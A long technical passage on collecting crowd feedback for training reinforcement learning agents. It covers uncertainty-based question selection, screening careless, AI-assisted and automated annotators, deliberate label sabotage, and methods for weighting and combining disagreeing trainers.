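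The program then measures its uncertainty about each action and asks about the most uncertain ones. The usual measure, Shannon entropy, is highest when a yes-or-no question is evenly balanced, at p = 0.5. That is misleading when there are more than two actions. With four actions, an agent that knows nothing gives each of them a probability of 0.25, and one that gives an action 0.5 already has a clear favourite. The method therefore rescales p first, where N is the number of actions:

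p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) / (N − 1))

uncertainty = −p′ × log₂(p′) − (1 − p′) × log₂(1 − p′)

With four actions, p = 0.25 becomes p′ = 0.5, which gives the maximum uncertainty of 1. The uncertainty is 0.54 at p = 0.7 and 0.08 at p = 0.97. The program would ask about the first action but not the last.

The tests used four simulated trainers, who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The table compares learning without feedback, with feedback on randomly chosen actions, and with feedback on the most uncertain actions. For the games, a higher score means faster learning. For the diabetes simulator, in which the agent doses insulin for a virtual patient, the figure is the share of time the patient's blood sugar was in the healthy range.

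| Task | No feedback | Random questions | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Pac-Man game | 547 | 632 | 661 |
| Taxi | 201 | 209 | 210 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easiest map with gates | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, hardest map with gates | 0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Diabetes, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Diabetes, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
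| Diabetes, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

In every row, most of the improvement comes from having feedback at all, and choosing which questions to ask adds a smaller amount. Choosing them matters most when there are few ways to succeed. On the hardest Frozen Lake map, where the agent must pass through particular gates, chosen questions raised the score by 38% over random ones, compared with 1% on the easiest map with gates. The paper suggests that in open settings the agent is often unsure because several actions are equally good, in which case an answer doesn't help much.

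These results may not carry over to a real crowd. The simulated trainers made mistakes equally often on easy and hard questions, but people tend to make more on hard ones. In some robot tests, Li and colleagues found that wrong answers did the most damage on pairs the reward model couldn't tell apart, which are the pairs that a search for uncertainty selects. The method also uses a simple learner that keeps a separate number for every state and action, which isn't practical for a robot with a camera. Its developers plan to test it with people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review that found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with anyone other than the people who developed them.

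A platform that chooses a whole batch of questions at once also risks repetition, because the 20 most uncertain may all concern the same doorway. *Themis* has a setting that spreads questions across different kinds of clip. DUO, a 2025 method described in *Active Query Selection*, similarly looks for pairs that are both informative and different from one another.

### Questions that go stale

The agent keeps learning while a question waits in the queue. How much this matters depends on the question. The answer to "Which of these states is closer to the goal?" doesn't change as the agent learns, but it can become useless, for example if it compares two spots in the first room after the agent has reached the third. GEAR's density model solves part of this problem automatically by keeping an old answer about a good but unreachable state from sending the robot there.

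Live signals go out of date much faster, because people judge an agent against what they have come to expect. They may praise a clumsy step toward the door in the first minute but criticise it in the tenth. COACH, a live method that Zhang and colleagues describe, treats each signal as a judgement of whether the action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour, so a "good" from the first minute is of little use once that behaviour has improved. GUIDE's imitating network has a similar problem because it learns from ten minutes of reactions to an unskilled agent and then judges a more skilled one.

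When an agent learns from a reward model, new answers can also make its habits out of date. In *Themis*'s tests on the game Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's score sometimes dropped sharply, always just after the reward model had retrained. Chouliaras and colleagues suggest that the agent needed time to adapt to the new rewards. HuGE should be less prone to such drops because new answers change where the agent explores, not what its policy imitates.

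The simplest way to keep questions fresh is to draw them from recent behaviour. *Themis* used clips from the last 50 games in its tests, and DUO favours pairs that resemble what the current policy would do. A platform also needs a rule for unanswered questions, and it makes sense to measure their age in attempts rather than minutes. In ten minutes, a simulated agent that makes 100 attempts a minute makes 1,000, so its questions may be obsolete, while a robot that makes one attempt a minute makes only ten. Serving the newest questions first would help people give answers the agent can use. The platform can still add late answers to old comparisons to the training data.

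## How can a platform screen out careless, automated and dishonest answers?

A platform can catch many careless trainers with a few control questions (questions with known answers). Automated accounts often answer these correctly, so the larger platforms now also check who holds an account and how the account is used. Nearly every check rejects some honest trainers, and when cheats are rare, a strict check can reject far more honest trainers than cheats.

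### Matching the remedy to the cause

A single wrong answer to a picture comparison is a tap on the wrong side, which looks the same whatever caused it. The pattern across many taps reveals more about the cause, which helps a platform choose a remedy.

| Cause | Likely pattern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood question | One trainer makes the same kind of mistake throughout | Clearer instructions, an example video, a practice question |
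| Unclear picture | Many trainers get the same pair wrong | A second camera view, an "I don't know" button |
| Fatigue | Mistakes increase late in the session | Shorter sessions |
| Random clicking for pay | Mistakes on easy pairs, very fast answers | Control questions, repeated questions |
| AI tools and automated accounts | Few reliable signs in the taps themselves | Identity checks, device checks, a question about a video |
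| Sabotage | Correct answers except on the pairs under attack | A limit on answers per person, random assignment of pairs |

Suppose a trainer thinks that "closer to the goal" means having the hand nearer to the next handle. Their answers will be careful and consistent, but wrong whenever an open door matters more. A platform would reject this trainer if it used a control question, but could make them a good trainer if it used a practice question and explained the right answer. Torne and colleagues didn't measure how many mistakes their introductory video prevented. A platform could find out by showing such a video to a random half of its trainers.

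An "I don't know" button keeps guesses out of the data. If a trainer can't tell the pictures apart in 20% of pairs, forcing a choice makes about 10% of all answers wrong. With the button, the project gets no answer for those pairs but avoids the mistakes. A trainer paid by the session could press it every time, which would waste money but not harm the agent.

Response times can expose people who tap before looking. The kitchen volunteers took about four seconds per pair, so an answer after half a second is probably a guess. The browser should start timing when both pictures have loaded, so that the response time doesn't include loading time.

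Speed is a poor guide to AI use, though. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran a survey about drones with 250 people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a rival platform that specialises in research. Suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes and the others six, although the difference could be chance. Many researchers nonetheless treat unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds had noticed AI use, and 28 of those 44 cited fast completion.

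A platform can also repeat a pair later in the session with the pictures swapped, a check that works even if nobody knows the right answer. A person who always taps "left" contradicts the earlier answer every time, and one who taps at random does so half the time. A trainer who misunderstood the question will still pass. A careful trainer may choose differently the second time if the pair is close, so the repeated pairs should be easy ones.

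### GEAR's four control questions

Balsells and colleagues combined three filters when they trained GEAR in Four Rooms. They admitted only people with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, which required a record of accepted work. They also discarded incomplete responses. Four of the 12 questions in each session came from a separate control task, and a worker could give at most one wrong answer and one "I don't know" on those four. The screening removed 12 of the 78 workers.

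GEAR's four-question test is weak because someone who taps left or right at random has a 31% chance of passing. Of the 16 equally likely outcomes, one has no mistakes and four have a single mistake, so five are passes. Someone who also uses the "I don't know" button at random passes 26% of the time. With ten questions and at most one mistake allowed, the chance of passing by random left-or-right taps falls to 11/1,024, or about 1%.

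If all 12 rejected workers were tapping at random, about five other random tappers probably passed. With eight useful questions each, they would have supplied around 44 of the 445 labels, half of them right by luck. Random tapping would then have made about 5% of all the labels wrong, which is well within what GEAR is likely to tolerate.

A longer test screens better but costs more, because trainers are paid for answers that teach the agent nothing. The next table assumes that 20% of new trainers answer at random and the rest are right 95% of the time. It also assumes that everyone answers eight useful questions and that the project pays everyone GEAR's rate of about 4.2 cents per question.

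| Test | Random tappers who pass | Careful trainers rejected | Wrong answers among those kept | Cost per answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 14% | 4.2 cents |
| Four questions, one mistake allowed | 31% | 1.4% | 8.3% | 7.3 cents |
| Ten questions, one mistake allowed | 1.1% | 8.6% | 5.1% | 12.8 cents |
| Ten questions, two mistakes allowed | 5.5% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 11.7 cents |

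Using ten control questions instead of four raises the cost by at least 60% and removes about three wrong answers in every hundred. A project that uses answers only to guide exploration can probably do without the longer test. The extra questions may be worth paying for when the answers define the reward, because mistakes then do more harm.

Control questions take up a much smaller share of a longer session. Ten of them make up 56% of a session with eight useful questions, but only 10% of one with 90. If each trainer gives only two minutes, the platform can't spread control questions over more useful ones unless it remembers how returning trainers did before.

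The questions also have to blend in. If they all come first or look different, a worker can concentrate on them and tap through the rest. The correct side should vary too, so that somebody who always taps "left" fails. If two of four correct answers are on the left and two are on the right, that worker gets two wrong every time, which is enough to fail.

Researchers can also check answers by hand. CrowdMAPS needs a researcher to check every suggestion, because the robot will imitate it. For comparisons, a sample may be enough. An expert can judge 50 pairs in three to eight minutes, but if five of the crowd's 50 answers are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. A sample this small can reveal a very high error rate, but it can't show whether new instructions helped a little. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*,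 add that elaborate quality control becomes less practical as the volume of data grows.

### Trainers who ask an AI

AI help is rare on at least one major platform, Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their records on the platform. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over that time. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but the 5% who used it most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

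The 1% may be too low, because about three quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

When Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in 2025, they suspected 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. They looked for people who had copied the questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using AI. Some who admitted it may have been clicking at random, but random clickers would also be of little use as trainers.

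Everyone in that survey had an approval rate above 98%, so a high rate did not rule out bad answers. This may be partly because researchers approve nearly every submission. In the Prolific records, they approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. Sixty of the assisted submissions came from studies whose instructions were known to forbid AI and had received a payment decision, and researchers approved all of them.

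Picture comparisons give people less reason to use a chatbot than written questions do, because taking a screenshot, uploading it and reading the reply takes longer than tapping an answer, which takes four seconds. People can still use one, though. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers doesn't cover.

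Simple measures against AI use have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, but a gap that small would arise by chance more than one time in ten. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, and suspected use fell from 84% to at least 27.5%. But 29% of people now gave worthless replies, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

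Control questions may still catch some people who use AI. Only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, even though the leading chatbots could answer it. Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through everything else.

### Accounts that run themselves

An AI agent can also complete the whole session, from opening the page to submitting the answers. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine such agents complete a survey. Running them cost between almost nothing and $1.81 per survey. GEAR paid $0.50 per session, so someone using one of the cheaper agents could make a profit if a session cost about as much to run as the survey and the platform didn't notice.

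Estimates of how many accounts are automated vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and reports that 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk were automated, compared with at most 1% on any other platform. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than automation or AI help. Platforms that recruit their own members cost more per answer but were the cheapest once the researchers removed poor data.

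Prolific funded that work, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), and owns the main detection tool, so outsiders can't test it. The automated answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests that old-fashioned scripts produced them. When the researchers gave the survey to three AI chatbots, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

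*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But failing doesn't prove that an account is automated. People tested in person were probably paying more attention than people at home, so some of the online failures may have come from distracted humans.

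The choice of test makes a large difference. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a trial by Prolific with 125 people and 125 runs by five AI agents. The last two columns below apply its results to 1,000 accounts, ten of them automated.

| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Agents caught out of 10 | People flagged out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks, such as "select 'strongly agree'" | 32% | 14% | 3 | 139 |
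| Pairs of questions that need consistent answers | 30% | 15% | 3 | 149 |
| Questions that AI can answer but people usually can't | 47% | 31% | 5 | 307 |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 10 | 287 |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 9 | 40 |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 10 | 69 |
| Prolific's own check | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 |

When only 1% of accounts are automated, even mouse tracking flags about four people for every agent. Mouse tracking also can't help when people answer on phones. Prolific's check made no mistakes in its trial, but the trial included only 125 people, so the check's true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.4%. At that rate, it would flag about 24 of the 990 people among 1,000 accounts.

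Ordinary attention checks are likely to become even weaker. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed them in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. Rilla and colleagues found no single check that reliably caught all nine of their agents, though written answers were best at separating agents from people. A platform that collects only taps lacks this signal, but it could recover some of it by asking trainers to explain one choice in a sentence. These explanations would also reveal misunderstandings.

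A question about a video is another promising check. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an experiment by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. A robot platform that already shows an example video could ask which door the arm opened second. This would also test a person's understanding. However, agents that follow video better may soon pass the check.

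### How the platforms have responded

Mechanical Turk's rules banned bots and scripts. Amazon shut the platform permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment" and the platform had been declining for years as workers moved to rivals. Nobody can now repeat GEAR's crowd experiments with the same pool of workers or the same qualification.

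The remaining platforms put more effort into vetting accounts. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says it uses identity checks, more than 50 pre-screening checks and, since February 2026, software that looks for automated behaviour. If a researcher finds an AI agent in a study, Prolific refunds twice the cost of the response. CloudResearch requires a government identity document and a matching selfie on its Connect platform, and monitors devices, mouse movements and typing.

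Account checks make it harder to run agents in large numbers. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that completing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining a believable account for months. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is sound. A project that shares an open link, as the kitchen experiment did, has no account history to examine. Such a project is safer with unpaid volunteers.

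Records that follow workers from project to project would help identify the few who rely heavily on AI. Without the heaviest 5% of users, the share of assisted submissions in the Prolific records would have been 0.4% instead of 1%. One robot project can't identify these workers from eight taps each, but a platform that has thousands of their submissions might.

### Deliberate sabotage

A saboteur does more damage than someone who taps at random, because random mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose careful trainers are right 95% of the time. If 20% of the crowd taps at random, 86% of all answers are right. If the same 20% always chooses the worse state, only 76% are right. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two states shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8 with random tapping and to 1.2 with sabotage. With enough answers per pair, the order stays correct until saboteurs make up about 47% of the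 crowd.

An attack on a few chosen pairs needs far fewer answers. Suppose 20 of a project's 445 questions concern one doorway, and a group wants to supply 11 of those answers. If trainers can choose their questions and each may answer eight, two accounts are enough. If the platform assigns questions at random, the group has to supply about 55% of all the answers, which takes 31 accounts. Random assignment and a limit per person protect against this attack, as long as one person can't easily open 31 accounts.

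Identity checks make extra accounts harder to obtain, and platforms can also look for related network addresses. In the 2025 survey, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Xu and Malkin say this may indicate coordination. But students in one residence can also share an address range, so related addresses justify a closer look but don't prove coordination.

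Control questions give little protection against a saboteur, who can answer honestly everywhere except at the doorway. Comparing each group of answers with the robot's later attempts may work better. If trainers keep saying that a spot is close to the goal, but no attempt from there gets closer, a researcher should recheck those answers.

Small amounts of bad data can matter when the errors point the same way. Sehgal and colleagues cite two simulations of AI-assisted survey answers. In one, a 10% rate of assistance reduced a measured effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. In the other, a 4.4% rate inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. Neither simulation involved sabotage or a robot, so the figures don't show how much poisoned feedback an agent can tolerate.

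An attacker can do less harm when the answers only guide exploration than when they define the reward. In both cases, the project should test the finished policy with a measure the crowd doesn't control, such as a sensor on the microwave door.

### Whom strict screening excludes

A test that catches nearly all random tappers also rejects useful trainers. On a ten-question test that allows one mistake, a person who is right 90% of the time fails 26% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time fails 62% of the time. Accepting these trainers but giving their answers less weight keeps some of the value that rejecting them would lose.

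The people in Prolific's trial had the highest approval ratings on the platform, yet 14% failed the attention checks and 29% failed the visual illusion tests. A less experienced crowd might do worse. Other checks probably exclude particular groups. A qualification based on past work shuts out newcomers, and identity checks shut out people who lack the right documents or don't want to share them. Mouse tracking may wrongly flag people who navigate with a keyboard because of a disability. Balsells and colleagues don't report how the 12 workers they discarded differed from the 66 they kept.

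A false accusation can also cost a worker money. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 39% had rejected submissions, 39% had blocked workers and 16% had withheld payment. Velutharambath and colleagues warn about punishing workers on unreliable evidence. A project can instead pay everyone and leave out the doubtful answers. In GEAR's Four Rooms experiment, paying all 12 excluded workers would have cost $6. This also pays cheats, so a platform would still have to remove accounts that fail repeatedly.

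Screening can remove honest disagreement when the "known" answer is one side's opinion. Suppose two of four control questions ask trainers to choose between an open door and a hand close to the next handle, and the researcher counts only the open door as correct. Every trainer who judges by the hand will fail the test. The remaining trainers will agree with one another only because the test removed those who disagreed.

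A platform can reduce this risk by testing its control questions on a few careful people and dropping any they disagree on. Comparing a fully open door with a closed one makes a safe control question, but comparing two half-finished states doesn't. Ibrahim and colleagues note that matters of taste may have no correct answer. When asking where a robot may park, the platform can check attention by also asking how many people are in the picture, but it shouldn't reject anyone for their view on parking.

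## How should disagreeing answers be combined?

A platform should give more weight to trainers who have proved reliable, but only once it has enough of each trainer's answers to judge. When people each answer about ten questions, a simple majority vote may work almost as well. If trainers disagree because they want different things, no weighting will find the right answer, so the project has to decide whose wishes the agent should follow.

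### Majority voting

In a majority vote, several trainers judge the same pair and the platform keeps the more popular choice. Suppose each trainer is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. With three trainers, all three are right 34% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78% of the time. With five trainers, the majority is right 84% of the time.

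But people who look at the same picture often make the same mistake. In the third column of the table, one pair in four misleads everybody, perhaps because the gripper hides the door handle, and each trainer is right 93% of the time on the rest. A single trainer is still right 70% of the time overall, but adding votes can't raise accuracy above 75%. The last column shows one pair that misleads 60% of trainers, so extra votes make the result worse.

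| Votes per pair | Independent mistakes | One pair in four misleads everybody | A pair that misleads 60% of trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% | 32% |
| 15 | 95% | 75% | 21% |

Asking several trainers about the same pair also uses up answers that could have gone to new pairs. An answer that is right 70% of the time carries about 0.12 bits of information. If 300 trainers each judge a different pair, their answers carry about 36 bits, whereas 100 majority votes of three carry about 25. New pairs are therefore usually better for an agent that learns a score for every state, since its network already averages out some random mistakes across similar states.

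Repeating a question makes more sense when new pairs would look much like the old ones, or when a few pairs matter a lot, such as those around the only doorway. Repeats also help identify reliable annotators. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) write in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* that too many repeats leave too few different pairs, but without enough repeats, poor annotators fill the data with mistakes.

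### Weighting trainers by reliability

As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, majority voting assumes that everyone is equally reliable. Suppose a trainer who is correct 90% of the time says "left", and two who are each correct 60% of the time say "right". If left is correct, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If right is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If both directions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that left is correct is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though the majority said "right".

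Over many pairs, a majority vote among these three would be right 79% of the time, which is worse than listening only to the best trainer. The best rule gives each vote this weight and adds up the weights on each side:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

The 90% trainer has a weight of 2.20 and each 60% trainer has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six 60% trainers to outvote the 90% trainer. Someone who taps at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is correct only 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so their "left" counts as a vote for "right".

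### Estimating reliability without known answers

Instead of paying for control questions, a platform can look at how often trainers agree with each other. If two trainers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make independent mistakes, then

2 × (share of pairs on which they agree) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Carla on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 56%. The left side of the formula is then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of Ana's 2p − 1. So 2p − 1 is 0.8, and Ana is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Carla.

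The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, in which case the three trainers would be right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time and would agree exactly as often. The platform can't rule this out from the answers alone, so it has to assume that most trainers are right more often than wrong, or check a few answers itself.

For larger crowds, the standard approach is the Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the trainers:

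1. **Start with a majority vote** on every pair.
2. **Score the trainers.** Each trainer's accuracy is the share of their answers that match the current estimates. If a pair is 80% likely to be "left", someone who said "left" gets 0.8 of a correct answer.
3. **Estimate the answers again**, weighting each trainer by the new accuracy.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** until the numbers stop changing.

This simplest version gives each trainer a single accuracy. The full method gives each trainer a separate accuracy for each correct answer, which helps when a trainer favours one side. Suppose a trainer says "left" 95% of the time when left is correct, but says "right" only 60% of the time when right is correct. Their "right" is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of right by 12 (0.60 / 0.05), while their "left" multiplies the odds of left by only 2.4 (0.95 / 0.40).

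Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the procedure can settle on a poor solution if it starts from bad estimates. The procedure also assumes that trainers' mistakes are independent. If most trainers overlook the same wall, it will rate them as reliable and lower its ratings of the few who noticed the wall.

Short sessions also make it hard to estimate a worker's accuracy. In GEAR's Four Rooms experiment, each worker answered eight useful questions. Even if six of those answers were known to be right, the worker's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. One remedy is to treat each newcomer as if they had already answered eight of ten questions correctly. Six out of eight then gives an estimate of 78%, and two out of eight gives 56% instead of 25%. This keeps a few unlucky answers from reversing a worker's votes.

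### Adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry model

Dawid–Skene needs several people to answer the same pairs, but agents usually learn from pairs that only one or two people have seen. Chen, Bennett and their co-authors' method, Crowd-BT, avoids this by building each trainer's quality, q, into the Bradley–Terry model. If P is the probability that the ordinary model gives to choosing A over B, then

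P(this trainer chooses A) = q × P + (1 − q) × (1 − P)

Each trainer has a quality q, which is 1 for a perfect trainer, 0.5 for someone who taps at random, and 0 for someone who always reverses the answer. When the scores give A a 95% chance, a trainer with q = 0.9 should pick A 86% of the time, and one with q = 0.1 only 14%. The method alternates between fitting the scores with the qualities held fixed and fitting the qualities with the scores held fixed. Chen and colleagues suggest starting everyone at q = 1, as long as the average trainer does better than chance.

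The scores make it possible to compare trainers who never saw the same pair. If Ana's answers imply that an open slider is worth more than a closed one, and Ben keeps choosing closed sliders in other pictures, Ben's q falls. In *Some people aren't worth listening to*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) used a cruder version of this idea to sort documents, with feedback from one person on each document. Their program recorded how often each person agreed with it and ignored those who agreed too rarely. It used everyone's feedback for the first few rounds, because filtering too early may exclude people who are correcting the program's mistakes.

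Another version gives each trainer their own rationality factor, β. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed an alternating method for fitting this model and proved that it converges under certain conditions. The version with q describes trainers who sometimes tap without looking, so a trainer with q = 0.8 picks the better state at most 80% of the time, however obvious the choice. The version with β describes trainers who struggle with close calls. A trainer with β = 0.5 picks the better state 62% of the time when the scores differ by 1, but 99% of the time when they differ by 10. Easy control questions would catch only the trainers who tap without looking, because the others get easy questions right.

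### Combining right/wrong signals

Advise, a method from 2013, combines signals that approve or reject a single action. If C is the trainer's accuracy and Δ is the number of "right" signals minus the number of "wrong" ones, then

chance that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose a trainer who is right 80% of the time has approved an action three times and rejected it once. Then Δ = 2, and the chance is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. With an accuracy of 60%, the same signals give 69%, and with 50%, which is random guessing, they give 50%.

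Advise uses the signals to adjust the agent's choices directly, without turning the signals into a reward. In the first example, the odds are 16 to 1. If the agent would have chosen this action 25% of the time, and nobody has judged the other three actions, the agent now chooses this one 84% of the time. With several trainers, the odds multiply. One approval from a trainer who is right 90% of the time and two rejections from trainers who are right 60% of the time give 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, or 80%, as in the earlier example with left and right.

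The original method needs to know C in advance. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested the effect of getting C wrong in a small Pac-Man game. The agent assumed that its simulated trainer was right 80% of the time, while the true figure was 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. It learned poorly whenever its assumption was wrong. An agent that estimated C as it learned did well in all four cases, though an agent given the true value did slightly better.

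### Does weighting produce better agents?

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) tested weighted votes with simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 trainers. Most trainers were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time, close to the 12% to 37% found in an earlier study of real people. The program calculated the weights from how the trainers' answers varied together, much like the calculation for Ana, Ben and Carla.

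Weighted votes were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The gain was larger when trainers differed more in reliability. In one crowd of 15, weighting reduced the error rate by about 4 percentage points, and agents trained on weighted votes earned more reward than those trained on majority votes on all three simulated walking and running tasks. In another crowd, the two kinds of vote were about equally accurate, and the agents performed more similarly.

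These gains are small for the cost, because every trainer had to answer every question. At GEAR's price of 7.4 cents a label, 15 answers about one pair would cost $1.11. Chhan and colleagues compared ways of combining the 15 answers, so their results don't show whether getting one answer on each of 15 different pairs would have been better.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that needs only one answer per pair. Alongside the reward model, it learns a trust value between −1 and 1 for each trainer. In most of the tests, three of four simulated trainers were reliable and the fourth either answered at random or systematically preferred the worse clip. When the fourth preferred the worse clip, an agent learning to sweep an object into place succeeded about 85% of the time with the new method. With PEBBLE, which treats all trainers equally,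 the success rate stayed near zero, and with the noise filter RIME it was about half that of the new method. When the fourth trainer answered at random, all the methods learned something and the differences were smaller.

A trainer who is always wrong can be more useful than one who guesses, because the method can reverse the wrong answers. With 500 comparisons from two reliable and three random trainers, a simulated walker scored 263. Replacing one of the random trainers with one who was always wrong raised the score to 533. Hosseini and colleagues found the same pattern in three of the four matched crowds they compared.

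This method works only if reliable trainers outnumber those who give reversed answers. In a test without an agent, it learned the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable trainers and one reversed, but in none with one reliable and three reversed. The method also gives each trainer a single trust value, so a saboteur who answers honestly everywhere except at one doorway would probably keep a high value.

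Both sets of agents learned from simulated trainers. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared simulated answers with those of a real crowd on standing, walking and running tasks. They found that the simulated answers were a good substitute only in some circumstances.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 100 real people in the *Uni-RLHF* data. It replaced the single reward model with four scoring networks and a router that sets how much each network counts for a given clip. One network might give higher scores to a stable gait and another to speed. On six walking and running tasks, this raised the agents' average score from 77.4 to 84.3.

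The improvement seems to depend on the size of the crowd. With the same number of pairs, four networks were barely better than one when the answers came from 10 people, but much better when they came from 100. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the networks capture people's different standards. But a larger crowd may also make a wider variety of mistakes, and the four networks were less affected by mistakes too. When the researchers flipped a further 30% of answers at random, agents trained with four networks kept 88% of their score, compared with 74% for those trained with one. The router also receives only the clip, not who judged it, so the method still produces one reward for everybody.

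### When trainers want different things

A method for detecting unreliable trainers can treat someone with a different aim as someone who is always wrong. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 people judging a hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. After 100 comparisons each, the four had weights around or below zero. With a negative weight, a person's vote for "higher" counts as a vote against it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override legitimate minority views in this way.

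Patterns of agreement can help show whether people disagree because they have different aims or because they are careless. Two people who tap at random agree only half the time, whereas people who share an aim agree much more often. In a simulated crowd of 150, a clustering program used the weights to find a group of about 110 and another of about 40, although it was not given the number of groups. When it combined the answers within each group, about 1% of the smaller group's combined answers were wrong and none of the larger group's were.

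The program could tell the groups apart only while the robot was unskilled. After more training, the robot could move forward and jump high at the same time, so both groups preferred the same clips and the program found only one group. To find out whether its trainers have different aims, a platform therefore has to show them clips in which the robot furthers one aim but sets back the other.

Measuring agreement doesn't distinguish an honest minority from a group of saboteurs, because both are consistent and oppose the majority. Earlier work on the same weighting method treated such a group as a cartel trying to mislead the rest. Asking a few members to explain a choice in a sentence would probably show which kind of group it is faster than collecting more comparisons.

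### One combined answer or several?

A single combined answer is better when the question has a correct answer, such as whether a door is open, because splitting the crowd would leave each group with fewer labels and gain nothing. Even when people's aims differ, a shared robot often has to have one behaviour, and a small crowd may not give enough answers to learn several. Chhan and colleagues mention a method for learning individual preferences that used 7,500 comparisons per person, 300 times as many as a typical kitchen volunteer gave.

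The main argument for keeping groups' answers separate is that a vote ignores how much people care. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer a robot to park in the corridor because it is closer, while 40 use wheelchairs and can't get past it there. A vote puts the robot in the corridor. If the platform keeps the groups' answers separate, someone can see the conflict and decide what to do about it. In a private home, the robot may not need a compromise, because it can learn what its own users want.

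If one robot has to serve several groups, the project also needs a rule for balancing them. The next table shows each group's score out of ten for two routes.

| Route | Group A (70% of people) | Group B (30%) | Average over everybody | Score from the less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Long | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |

The average favours the short route, while a rule that protects the less satisfied group favours the long one. The choice between these rules is about fairness, so neither is more accurate.

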